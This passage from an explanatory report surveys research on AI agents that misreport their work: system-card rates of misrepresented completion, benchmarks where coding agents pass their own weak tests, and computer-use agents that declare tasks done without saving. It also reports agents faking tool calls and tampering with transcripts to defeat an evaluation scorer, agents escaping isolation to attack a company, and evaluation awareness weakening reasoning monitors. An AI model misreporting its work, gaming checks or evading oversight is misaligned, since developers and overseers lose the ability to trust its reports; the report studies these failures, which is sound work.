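| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated ChatGPT conversations | Misrepresented work completion | About 30% lower |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Misbehaviour of any kind at severity 3 | Higher |
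| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty | Misleading final responses | About a quarter of the rate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | Tasks with an unavailable search tool | No mention of the problem in the final message | About a tenth of the rate |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 54,218 simulated coding tasks at OpenAI | Misbehaviour of any kind at severity 1 or 2 | 13.62%, down from 19.46% |
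| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | The same 54,218 tasks | Misbehaviour of any kind at severity 3 or above | 0.063%, down from 0.135% |

On the measures closest to false completion claims, each newer model did better than the one before. But OpenAI used a different measure for each pair of models, so the 30% reduction and the fourfold reduction can't be combined into a trend across all three. Severity-3 misbehaviour in coding rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and fell again with Astra, although OpenAI expanded its monitoring from 6 categories of misbehaviour to 11 between the two cards.

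The fourfold difference is good evidence that Astra reports its coding work more honestly than GPT-5.6 Sol in situations that encourage misreporting. It is weak evidence of how often Astra misreports work in normal use, because OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and says it doesn't expect the same rates in real traffic. OpenAI also left out the instructions against such behaviour that it gives the models in its own products, so the models may misreport less often in those products than in the test.

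The low-severity figures come closer to ordinary use. The monitor flagged something at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62% of Astra's tasks. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that became less common, but OpenAI does not say in its discussion how many of the remaining flags were for overclaiming. OpenAI says the overall prevalence of misaligned behaviour is very low. That seems fair for the 34 tasks flagged at severity 3, but less so for the lower severities, where OpenAI places most overclaiming.

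Part of the fall in flags could also come from weaker detection. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in these simulations by judging the model's written reasoning, and it found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal it there. False completion claims are especially easy to miss this way. On impossible coding tasks, OpenAI found cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol planned in its reasoning to disclose a problem but then presented unverified work as completed, and a monitor that read only the reasoning missed them. This concern applies less to the coding-deception test, which counts statements in the final response.

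Astra may also behave better because it suspects it is being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol, so awareness stated in the reasoning doesn't explain that difference. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage, found such awareness in about half of the samples at maximum effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

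Another limitation is that OpenAI simulated only the last turn of each conversation. Astra continued from earlier work, often by other models, and then reported on the result. In real use it would have to keep track of its own work over the whole session, which might make its final report more or less accurate.

Outside tests can make the same models look much worse. Smyth and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 models misled the user in more than 90% of the file reviews they left incomplete. The reviews were designed to be demanding, and the figure excludes those the models completed. The gap between this figure and OpenAI's low rates is mostly due to what each group counted.

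### Anthropic and METR

Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic also tests for this behaviour, scoring "false completion claims" in the shared system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and in the card for Claude Sonnet 5. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has the advantage of access to its own models. But each company defines its own test, so Anthropic's scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's rates of "misrepresenting work completion".

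The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model shows no new concerning alignment properties. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic also acknowledges in the card that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Subagents are agents to which the main agent delegates part of the work.

When one agent relays another's claim, it can be harder to say which of them made a false report. Suppose the agent fixing the date parser asks a subagent to run the full test suite. The subagent runs a few tests and replies that everything passes, and the main agent passes this on to the developer. The main agent has accurately repeated what it was told, and its own messages may not contradict the claim. The missing tests would be visible only in the subagent's log. The developer receives the same false report whichever agent it started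 with, but delegation makes it harder to trace.

The main agent could avoid this by saying that it got the result from a subagent and hadn't checked it. It could also read the test output itself, which takes little effort compared with repeating the work. Developers who rely on delegated work should probably ask for the test output as well as the summary.

METR, an independent research organisation that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, said in 2026 that models "overclaim". Smyth and colleagues cite this remark, along with cases METR documented of agents fabricating accomplishments or presenting them misleadingly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, likewise describes frontier agents that oversell incomplete work. These accounts help establish that false claims also occur outside tests built to look for them, but neither includes a rate.

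METR also found more cheating on its hardest tasks, though cheating is not the same behaviour as falsely claiming success.

A later METR investigation raises doubts about whether agents' transcripts can be trusted. It examined an incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of isolation during a security evaluation and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Some agents expected the evaluation's scorer to inspect their transcripts and tried out ways of tampering with them. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These agents were trying to defeat an evaluation, so the finding is weak evidence of how often agents fake tool calls in ordinary coding. But anyone who uses a transcript to check an agent's report needs a log that the agent cannot write to.

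## Coding agents that pass their own tests and miss the requirement

A log that the agent cannot alter will expose an invented test run. It helps less when the agent ran tests that passed but checked the wrong thing.

### How a misreading survives its own test

Suppose the bug report says that the date parser misreads `03/04/2026`, and the project's documentation specifies that dates in this format put the day first. Without checking the documented format, the agent assumes that the month comes first. It changes the parser to return 4 March, writes a test that expects 4 March, and sees the test pass. It then stops work and reports that it fixed the bug and that the new test passes.

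The log shows that the tests ran, but the developer wanted 3 April, so the report fails only the outcome standard. Someone has to reread the requirement to catch the mistake.

The agent's test can still catch coding slips, and would have failed if the parser had returned 5 March. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) injected bugs into code and counted how many the tests caught. Tests that agents had added caught 68.1%, compared with 45.6% for the existing regression tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's own tests. The injected bugs made the code depart from its intended behaviour, so these rates don't measure whether a test would catch an agent's misreading of what that behaviour should be. The study also found that agents write most of these tests after the fix, and that few of the tests have a recorded run in which they failed before passing. Without such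 a run, there is little evidence that a test detects the original bug.

A self-check can also pass because it covers too little or shares an assumption or error with the code it tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) examined 249 failed submissions by agents writing finite-element code, which engineers use to calculate how structures behave under load. In 71 of them (28.5%), the submitted code and the agent's reference calculation shared an unvalidated assumption or error. A separate category covers checks that left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs, though the categories often overlapped. In one case, an agent's solver passed the agent's own tests but failed all six of the benchmark's checks.

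Writing more tests doesn't necessarily help. *VerifierBench* (2026) asked agents to write verifiers, and some contained restrictions that the task did not justify. The agent tested one such verifier, for a bug in the web framework Django, only on solutions that the restriction allowed, so its tests did not expose the restriction. *VerifierBench* calls this "confirmatory self-testing" and points out that more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the restriction either.

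### How failed sessions end

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) studied how coding agents end long pieces of work. Its benchmark has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua and then updates it from Lua 5.1 to 5.5, one version per request. The agent has two to four hours for each request and starts from the code it left after the previous one. A verifier then grades the result, mostly on tests the agent has not seen.

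Nine models each attempted every task four times. The strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of its steps but completed the whole task in 18.5% of its attempts. Zeng and colleagues then sampled 2,157 steps and had Claude Opus 5.5 label the agent's final message in each, without telling it which model had written the message or whether the step had passed.

| Final report on a failed step | Share of failed steps |
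|---|---|
| Says the step is complete and names no shortcoming | 52% |
| Names a failing check, missing feature or other open problem | 26% |
| Gives the time budget as the reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

A second round of labelling on 209 of the steps gave the same label in 94.5% of comparisons, so the labels are at least repeatable.

Lack of time explains few of the failures, since only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time budget. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of its budget and left 77 to 93 minutes unused. The exceptions were Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro, which exhausted the budget in 39% and 24% of their failed steps.

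When the same model both passed and failed the same step, its failing sessions also lasted about as long as its successful ones, with a median ratio of 1.05. Zeng and colleagues conclude that agents are limited by when they judge the work to be complete. They add that their data can't show whether a larger budget would help, because failing agents seldom use up the budget they have.

The 52% figure probably overstates how often agents declared broken work complete. In 18 of the tasks, the agent has to speed up a software library without changing its output, and a step passes only if the speedup exceeds that of a reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps in these tasks, the output was correct but the code was too slow. An agent that made a library three times faster and said it was finished may have missed the threshold without misdescribing how the code works. But these tasks contain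 only 113 of the benchmark's 574 steps, and even if every attempt at those steps had failed, they would account for only about 30% of all failures.

In one session, Claude Fable 5.1 built a layout engine for CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. It accepted the engine after every public test passed, but the engine gave the wrong size to floats, elements pushed to one side so that text flows around them. Only 2 of the public tests covered floats, compared with 22 of the hidden tests. The agent hadn't written the public tests, so the failure was due more to their poor coverage of floats than to the agent misinterpreting the requirement.

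In a mail-server task, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote a test that put a command's arguments in the wrong order. It then reversed the order in its code to match the test, although the specification in its workspace gave the correct order. The agent introduced this error because it treated the test as the authority on what the code should do.

In other sessions, the agent saw evidence of the defect and stopped anyway. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noticed a "not a number" value where the documentation specified zero, but accepted it because the code inherited from the previous release behaved the same way. It stopped with more than three hours left. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) reports a similar problem in at least 43 of 300 failed attempts at another set of coding tasks. In those attempts, the agent's own test output included a test that later failed in grading, and that test was still failing when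 the agent last mentioned it.

According to Zeng and colleagues, runs that passed a step differed from runs that failed it mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In one failing run, for instance, GPT-6 Astra upgraded a library without being asked, which changed how a web application handled two requests. In a passing run, the agent made the same upgrade but compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference and undid the change. These examples were selected, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how much of the failure rate it accounts for.

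An agent's checks are less reliable after it has made an error. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents add features to a codebase in stages, looked at stages that ended with a passing self-test. These stages failed the hidden tests 28.7% of the time after a passed stage and 75.5% of the time after a failed one. The agent may be building and testing each new feature on top of an earlier misreading, or some tasks may be hard from start to finish. Neither benchmark fully separates these explanations.

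### Which requirements agents miss

Park (2026), in *Terminal-Bench 3.0*, describes the misread requirements in more detail. Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through the command line. Park works at Turing, which supplies training and evaluation data for AI models and contributed the tasks she analyses. She ran ten combinations of model and harness eight times each on 45 of Turing's hardest tasks, 3,600 trials in total.

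After removing faults in the harness and the verifier, Park attributed 2,980 failures to the agents. In 65.4% of these failures, the agent ran its own checks, read them as passing and declared success.

| Type of failure | Failures | Tasks | Claimed success after a passing check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread the problem | 1,143 (38.4%) | 18 | 65% |
| Left out a stated requirement | 857 (28.8%) | 13 | 60% |
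| Missed a numeric threshold | 659 (22.1%) | 10 | 77% |
| Broke when operations overlapped or repeated | 267 (9.0%) | 4 | 67% |
| Delivered nothing usable | 54 (1.8%) | 17 | 0% |

The share of failures of each type closely follows the mix of tasks, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. This is because Park classified each failure by the failure mode that the task's reviewers had in mind. For example, 18 of the 45 tasks (40%) belong to the "misread the problem" type, and so do 38.4% of the failures. The last column is more informative because it shows that confident false claims were common for every type of failure in which the agent delivered something.

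One of the tasks involves a key-value store, a simple database that in this case keeps copies of its data on several machines. When a user deletes an entry, the database leaves a marker called a tombstone, so that a machine that missed the deletion can't bring the old value back. The agent's code didn't check these markers when it repaired out-of-date copies, and a deleted value reappeared. The agent had reported that all 14 of its end-to-end tests passed, with identical output in five consecutive runs. But none of those runs included a machine that had missed a deletion, so repeating them couldn't reveal the bug.

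Another agent ran a program 100 times and correctly reported that the output never changed. The verifier found that the output depended on how the program divided its work between parallel tasks, and the agent had used the same division in every run.

In a clinical-data task, the agent applied the right rule to the wrong group of patients and then checked the output against its own reading of the rule. This is the same error as in the date-parser example. In a forecasting task, the forecast error had to stay below a stated threshold, but the agent never calculated it. It checked only that its file had 2,400 rows, no missing values and plausible levels. Failures of this type should be among the easiest for an agent to catch, since the threshold is given in the task, but they had the highest rate of confident false claims of any type in the table.

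Park argues that agents need checks that could disprove their reading of a task, and that the challenge for training is to teach models to produce such evidence. Turing sells data for that purpose, so it would benefit if AI companies agreed, and it also chose the tasks. The 65.4% figure therefore shouldn't be taken as a rate for everyday programming. But Zeng and colleagues reached a similar basic finding with different tasks and newer models.

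### What an agent's self-check is worth as evidence

In Park's trials, the agent ran a validation command in 76.4% of the runs that passed and 76.8% of the runs that failed. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 60% chance that an agent's work is right, and then learns that the agent checked it. Out of 1,000 such runs, 600 would be right and 458 of those would include a check. The other 400 would be wrong, and 307 of those would include one. The chance that a checked run is right is therefore

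`458 / (458 + 307) ≈ 60%`

so the developer has learned almost nothing. The same calculation works for other things an agent might report. The last row uses the rates from *Multi-step SWE*.

| What the developer learns | Rate in passing runs | Rate in failing runs | A 60% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent ran a validation command (Park) | 76.4% | 76.8% | 60% |
| Agent asserted success (Park) | 80.6% | 84.3% | 59% |
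| Agent hedged or flagged a gap (Park) | 7.1% | 3.7% | 74% |
| Agent reported completion and named no shortcoming (Zeng and colleagues) | 73% | 52% | 68% |

It seems odd that an admitted gap would make success more likely, and the number of cases is small. At most 620 of Park's trials passed, and 7.1% of those is no more than 44. The result may also reflect which models hedge. In *Multi-step SWE*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 named gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, compared with at most 37% for any other model, and they also passed the most steps. A developer who already knows which model did the work might therefore learn much less from a hedge.

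In *Multi-step SWE*, a completion report is weak evidence that a step passed, and is less useful than knowing which model wrote it. The report raises the chance that the step passed from 57% to 74% for Claude Opus 5.5, and from 14% to 18% for Grok 4.7.

Park's comparison has two weaknesses. It pools ten configurations and 45 tasks, so if agents check their work more often on hard tasks, the pooled figures could hide a real benefit from checking. It also counts any validation command, whatever the result. *FeatureArc* addresses much of this by comparing runs of the same stage of the same task according to whether the last self-test passed. On average, runs that ended with a passing self-test passed the hidden tests 52.9% of the time, only five percentage points more than runs that ended with a failing one (47.9%).

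Testing could still improve an agent's work, since the agent may find and fix several errors before it stops. But nearly every run ends with passing tests, whether the work is correct or not, so the final test results may be weak evidence that it is.

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, tested whether writing tests helps agents solve more issues on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write new test files, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner not to. GPT-5.2 wrote tests for 466 issues where it had previously written none, but it solved 359 issues both with and without the request. Gemini 3 Pro solved 5 fewer when asked to write tests.

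When told not to write tests, Kimi solved 13 fewer issues and DeepSeek solved 9 fewer. Neither drop was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include a loss of about six percentage points. The agents could still run the projects' existing tests or check their code in other ways. The experiment therefore suggests that new test files make little difference to whether these models succeed, but it does not show how well they would do without any checking.

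The contents of the tests may help explain the weak effect. The five models that wrote enough test files to compare used more statements that print a value than assertions, which check a condition automatically. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per issue. The print statements and more than half of the assertions depended on the agent's idea of the right answer, because the agent had to recognise a wrong printed value or supply the exact value that the assertion required.

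### When outside tests pass as well

Tests that somebody else wrote aren't based on the agent's misreading, but they can still fail to check the requirement. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* examined 184 failed attempts in which the agent's last test run passed and the agent then claimed success. In 93, that last run used the project's own test suite. Such suites mostly check what the software could do before the request, so an agent can pass them without doing what the developer asked.

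A patch can be incorrect even if it passes tests written for the issue it addresses. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reviews an experiment in which one tool wrote code and another generated tests for the same issue. Among the patches that passed the generated tests, 50 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 229 (21.8%) and 58 of GPT-4o's 176 (33.0%) failed the tests that the researchers had withheld. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

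Patches can also pass the withheld tests and still be unacceptable to a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents without being told who had written them. METR found that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, so METR accounted for their inconsistency by expressing the agents' results as a share of that baseline. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score.

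The maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the problem, because it broke other code, or because its quality was poor. A badly written patch may still do everything the issue asked, so the rejections don't show that half of the passing patches didn't work. The agents also had a single attempt without the feedback that human contributors usually get, and METR does not claim that they were incapable of passing review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

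Security patches allow a more direct comparison between removing a symptom and meeting the requirement. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected 112 bugs from 84 open-source projects, each with an input that triggered the fault, the project's existing tests, and the tests the developers added with their fix. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases, but its patches passed the developers' tests in only 60.7%. Of the patches that stopped the crash, 32.7% failed the developers' tests.

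One of the bugs is in `range()`, a PHP function that produces a list of values between two endpoints. The call `range(9.9, [])` crashed because the function treated an empty list as text. A patch can stop the crash by rejecting any call in which one endpoint isn't text. Such a patch passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects `range(9.9, '0')`, which is supposed to work. The developers' fix stops the crash and keeps that call working, and the test they added checks for this.

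Le and colleagues also tested what happens when the agent can see the crash test. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.0 a short program that triggered the fault for each of 62 bugs in Go projects. The share of crashes it stopped rose from 69.4% to 95.2% (16 more bugs), and the share of patches that passed the developers' tests rose from 41.9% to 48.4% (4 more bugs). Each condition had only one run per bug, so the smaller rise could be chance. Still, most of the improvement was on the test the agent could see. *Building to the Test* (2026) found a more extreme case, in which agents passed the tests they were given but left the library they had been asked to build unused or missing.

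*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with 11 agents patching vulnerabilities in C and C++. Checking only that the crash had stopped inflated the agents' success rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. The equivalent factor for Claude Opus 4.7 in Le and colleagues' data is about 1.5.

Developers' tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an issue whose tests import a function with a specific name. A correct solution doesn't need to use that name, so many valid patches fail. Le and colleagues accept that some of their developers' tests may be too narrow in the same way, so some of the patches in the 32.7% may be acceptable. The `range()` patch is still wrong, because it rejects calls that PHP is meant to accept, and programs that rely on those calls would stop working.

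## Web and computer-use agents that stop one step short

A coding agent can usually check its work by running it, but an agent that operates a computer through the screen often has to judge from a page's appearance whether a change has taken effect. Many applications don't apply a change until the user commits it, for example by pressing Save, Send or Submit. An agent that does everything except this last step leaves a screen that looks almost finished, even though the change hasn't happened.

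### How an agent judges that a change took effect

In *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), eight blind people used an agent for everyday work on their own Windows computers for three weeks. They gave it 1,258 commands in 12 applications, including Word, Excel and Zoom. The agent ran on GPT-5, and the researchers later repeated the commands with four other models.

At each step, the agent's harness, OLLA, sends the model the user's command, a screenshot, the recent history, and a structured list of the buttons, menus and text boxes on the screen. The model replies with one action, such as clicking a named button. When it judges the task complete, it returns `done`, and OLLA announces this aloud.

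The model has to infer from the next screenshot and list of controls whether Word has written a file or Outlook has sent a message, because nothing in this process confirms it. *DevicesWorld* separates three things that agents tend to confuse: whether the agent has issued an action, whether the interface looks right, and whether the result exists.

An agent can misjudge from the screen whether a task is done. A form with every field filled in looks complete before the agent submits it. A settings window may display a new value as soon as the agent selects it, even if the application keeps the old value until the agent presses OK. Clicking Delete may only open a confirmation dialog. Some pages also look the same before and after a successful action, so an agent that sees no change can't tell whether its click missed, the application is still working, or the task is done.

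Sometimes an action never runs because the agent writes it in the wrong format. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (Shahnovsky and Dror, 2026) describes an agent that tried to scroll down a page by writing `scroll [direction=down]`. Its harness accepted only `scroll [down]`, so the page didn't scroll.

### Exporting a Word document, click by click

One of the commands in Kodandaram and colleagues' study was "Save this file as a PDF", given in Word. The agent found the export option and selected PDF, but it never clicked Save, the last step needed to create the file.

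Kodandaram and colleagues conclude that the agent could find the path but had trouble recognising the point at which the selected option takes effect. A successful export is hard to recognise because it leaves little trace in the application. Word creates a separate file and leaves the open document unchanged, so a screenshot taken after a successful export may look just like one taken before it. To be sure, the agent would have to open the folder and look for the PDF.

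The study doesn't report whether the agent then returned `done` or kept going, so the case clearly shows a missed commit action but may not include a false completion claim. If the agent returned `done`, the user would have heard that the task was complete. The simulated customers in tau2-bench's telecom tasks can check the result themselves, but a blind user would have had to search the folder with a screen reader to discover that the file was missing.

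Kodandaram and colleagues count "termination failures" but don't count missed commit actions separately. They found termination failures in 410 of 2,148 partial completions (19.1%) across the five models, and in 76 of 431 (17.6%) for GPT-5 alone. A partial completion is a run in which the agent carried out at least one required step without finishing the task.

These counts include runs in which the agent stopped too early, kept going without changing anything, or repeated the same action, so they are not rates of early stopping. In one run, the agent created a new Excel sheet as asked, failed to return `done`, and kept adding sheets. The 410 runs, 6.5% of all 6,290, are therefore an upper limit on early stops among the partial completions. The paper describes the PDF export as a different kind of late failure, so the 410 may not include it.

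### Acting on a step that never happened

An agent can also wrongly assume that a step in the middle of a task succeeded, and then act on that assumption. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that had to contact several colleagues about invalid passwords through a workplace chat system. After writing to Mike Chen, it needed to click a button and type Mark Johnson's name to open a conversation with him. The agent put both actions into one malformed command, and the page stayed on Mike's conversation. The agent assumed that the page had changed and sent Mark's password to Mike.

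Zhang and colleagues treat these as two different faults. The malformed command was a wrong action, which an agent may take because it doesn't know the interface. They call sending the message a hallucinated action, because it contradicted the page the agent was viewing. If the agent had then reported sending both messages, a verifier that only counted sent messages would have accepted the report.

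To study such errors, researchers freeze a run just before the point where an agent is likely to go wrong and ask a model for the next action. Another language model then judges whether that action fits the instructions, the history and the current page. Every model is tested in the same situation, but the method doesn't measure how often such situations arise in ordinary use, or whether an agent would notice its mistake a few steps later. The triggers seem common, though, since they include inaccurate clicks, technical glitches and other people changing the page.

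### Failed runs that end with a declaration of completion

*DevicesWorld* directly counts how often computer-use agents wrongly declare a task complete. Its tasks span Android phones, Linux desktops and a simulated smart home, and each run is limited to 50 steps. Across five systems, the agent declared completion in 58.3% of failed runs and ran out of steps or time in the other 41.7%. The third column of the table is calculated from the published rates in the other columns.

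| System | Passed | Declared completion but failed | Exhausted the budget | Share of failures declared complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 66.0% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 12.0% | 54.5% | 33.5% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 35.0% | 60.9% |
| UFO³ (running GPT-5.5) | 12.5% | 49.0% | 38.5% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 34.5% | 56.0% | 38.1% |

Qwen3.7-Plus declared completion in a much smaller share of its failed runs than GPT-5.5 did, because it ran out of budget more than twice as often and so made fewer claims. Those claims were only slightly more reliable. Assuming every passing run also ended with a declaration, about 78% of Qwen's completion claims were wrong, compared with 85% of GPT-5.5's.

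These rates are so high partly because the tasks were very hard for the agents. Every system except UFO³ also received the text history of only its last ten steps, so late in a long run it couldn't check whether it had saved a note near the start.

Missed commit actions account for only a minority of the false declarations. The closest category covers runs in which the agent tried to create, save, send, open or submit something and declared the task complete without checking, but the verifier found no result. This category made up 19.7% of GPT-5.5's false declarations, the largest share for any model, or about 13% of all its runs. It also includes cases where the agent pressed Save and the save failed, so cases where the agent never performed the commit action must be rarer.

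More often, the result existed but was wrong, or the agent had worked on all the relevant devices but left conditions unmet on at least two of them (25.7% of false declarations). The systems also differed in their less common errors. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest share of results in the wrong place (11.0%), such as a note saved on the wrong phone.

UFO³, in which a planner divides the task among agents for individual devices, had the largest share of omitted parts (20.4%). Dividing the work added another point at which a reported failure could be lost. A device agent could report that it had not created a required result and still signal that it was finished, and the planner would then mark that part as complete.

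An agent can run out of budget one step short of finishing a task without claiming that it succeeded. In 34.9% of the runs that exhausted their budget, the agent had reached the output stage but couldn't complete the operation on the target device. For example, it might fill in a web form but fail to confirm the submission.

### Agents that run out of steps

Other results suggest that running out of steps is the bigger problem, at least for some agents. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh et al., 2026) tested agents on 300 tasks across 20 web applications that imitate services such as Slack, Notion and Airbnb. Each run had a limit of 50 browser actions. With GenericAgent, a simple harness that asks the model for some reasoning and one action at a time, 878 of 1,683 failed runs (52.2%) hit the limit. The paper's success rates imply about 1,900 failures, however, so the true overall share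 may be closer to 46%. For Claude Opus 4.7, 155 of 224 failed runs (69%) hit the limit.

The pattern was very different for agents running in coding harnesses, which hit the limit in only 92 of 633 failed runs (14.5%).

| Harness and model | Failed runs out of 300 | Failed runs that hit the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 113 | 3.5% |
| OpenCode, Qwen 3.8 Max Prime | 133 | 3.8% |
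| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 113 | 8.0% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 118 | 20.3% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156 | 32.1% |

This comparison can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, because most of the models ran in only one type of harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran in both and passed 29.3% of tasks with GenericAgent and 48.0% with OpenCode, so the harness clearly affects success, and it probably also affects how runs end. The 52.2% figure is a reason not to assume that web agents mostly fail by stopping early, but it doesn't apply to the strongest agents in the study.

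Kerboua and colleagues found that some short runs ended with a refusal or a request for clarification, so a run that ended before the limit didn't necessarily end with a false claim. In one task, Codex generated six code files on its own machine but didn't finish creating them in the cloud-storage application. It admitted in its final answer that one file was still missing. In another task, Claude Code wrongly concluded that a page it had been told to publish didn't exist, but it didn't claim to have published it. The other agents found the page and published it.

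They also found agents that prepared records without saving them, or gave an answer in their final message when the task was to update a page. In one run, Kimi 3.1 Pro collected the details for a sales order from two applications and filled in the order in a third. It reached the 50-step limit before saving, and the last screenshot showed the order marked "Not Saved". The agent may well have intended to save the order, so this looks more like slow work than a failure to recognise that it had to save.

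Two Gemma models provide a clearer example of stopping one step short. They were asked for the closing date and status of a sales deal, and when the task is a question, the commit action is sending the answer. Both models clicked through to a page that showed this information, then called `done` without sending an answer.

### Different meanings of "early stop"

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GTA*, reviewed a random sample of 100 failed web tasks and found early stopping in 40% of them, meaning that the agent gave a final answer after finding only part of the evidence. For example, one task asks for the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair has the higher customer rating. An agent that answers after finding the details of only one pair has stopped early.

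The tasks only require agents to find information, so the missing step is never a click on Save or Submit. The 40% figure is closer to evidence about search agents that leave some of a question's constraints unchecked.

Stopping early also overlaps with other causes of failure. Huang and colleagues report that agents failed to reach all the required pages in 90% of the sample and relied too heavily on search boxes in 40%. With 90 runs in one category and 40 in another, at least 30 of the 100 must be in both, so in at least three quarters of the early stops the agent had also failed to reach a page it needed. It may have stopped because it treated its evidence as sufficient or because it couldn't find the rest. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

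Shahnovsky and Dror use "early stop" to mean almost the opposite of a premature declaration of completion. In their study, the harness ended a run if the agent kept repeating an action, produced three invalid actions in a row, or reached the 30-step limit. On 96 tasks whose answers required several items, this happened 24 times with an agent that chose one action at a time and 28 times with an agent that planned the whole task in advance.

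None of these runs produced a final answer, so none contained a claim that the task was done. *DevicesWorld* would classify a run that reached the step limit as budget exhaustion rather than a declaration of completion. Adding Shahnovsky and Dror's early stops to Huang and colleagues' would therefore combine agents that were too ready to finish with agents that couldn't finish. Interpreting a paper's rate of "early stopping" requires knowing whether the agent or the harness ended the run.

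### Partial scores and full completion

Some benchmarks give partial credit, which can make an agent that never quite finishes look fairly successful. Kerboua and colleagues divide each task into criteria and calculate

`S = (1/n) × (b_1 + b_2 + ... + b_n)`

where `n` is the number of criteria and `b_i` is 1 if the run meets criterion `i` and 0 if it doesn't. A run passes only if `S = 1`. If one criterion depends on another that the run has failed, both count as failed.

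In one task, the agent must create a file recording that a client meeting has moved to the following Thursday. The task has four criteria: the agent viewed the project's chat history, it typed the right name for a new file, the file contains the new date, and the file exists. An agent that reads the chat and types the name but never creates the file meets two criteria and scores 0.5, although it has produced nothing the user can use.

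The average partial score for a set of runs includes the runs that passed, each of which contributes a full point. If `P` is the average partial score and `F` the share of runs that passed, the average score of the failed runs is

`(P − F) / (1 − F)`

For Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol, this is `(0.750 − 0.623) / (1 − 0.623)`, or about 34%.

| Harness and model | Tasks fully completed | Average partial score | Average score on failed tasks |
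|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% | 75.0% | 34% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% | 73.5% | 30% |
| OpenCode, Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 73.8% | 33% |
| OpenCode, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.0% | 63.8% | 30% |
| GenericAgent, Gemma 4 31B | 30.3% | 46.0% | 23% |
| GenericAgent, Claude Opus 4.7 | 25.3% | 35.4% | 14% |

Every agent in the table has a partial score 10 to 16 percentage points higher than its completion rate. For someone who needs the whole task done, the completion rate is the relevant figure, and Codex's partial score of 75.0% would be misleading.

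The low partial scores on failed tasks don't establish that few agents came close to finishing. In the coding harnesses, 375 of the 633 failed runs earned some credit, and these met about half of their criteria on average. The agent in the example above also earned half credit, and it was perhaps a click or two from success. An agent that had completed only the first half of a long task could get the same score.

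Kodandaram and colleagues instead measure progress by dividing the number of required steps the agent completed by the number in the shortest route their annotators found. GPT-5's partial completions covered 68.3% of the required steps on average, but this figure isn't directly comparable with the scores in the table. If a task takes five steps and the agent misses only the final Save, it scores 80% on this measure. The same missed click could halve its score under Kerboua and colleagues' criteria, because every criterion that requires the saved file would fail.

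## Requirements dropped from multi-part tasks

A task with ten or twenty parts gives an agent many more chances to leave something out than a single step like pressing Save does. Most of these omissions have no visible effect.

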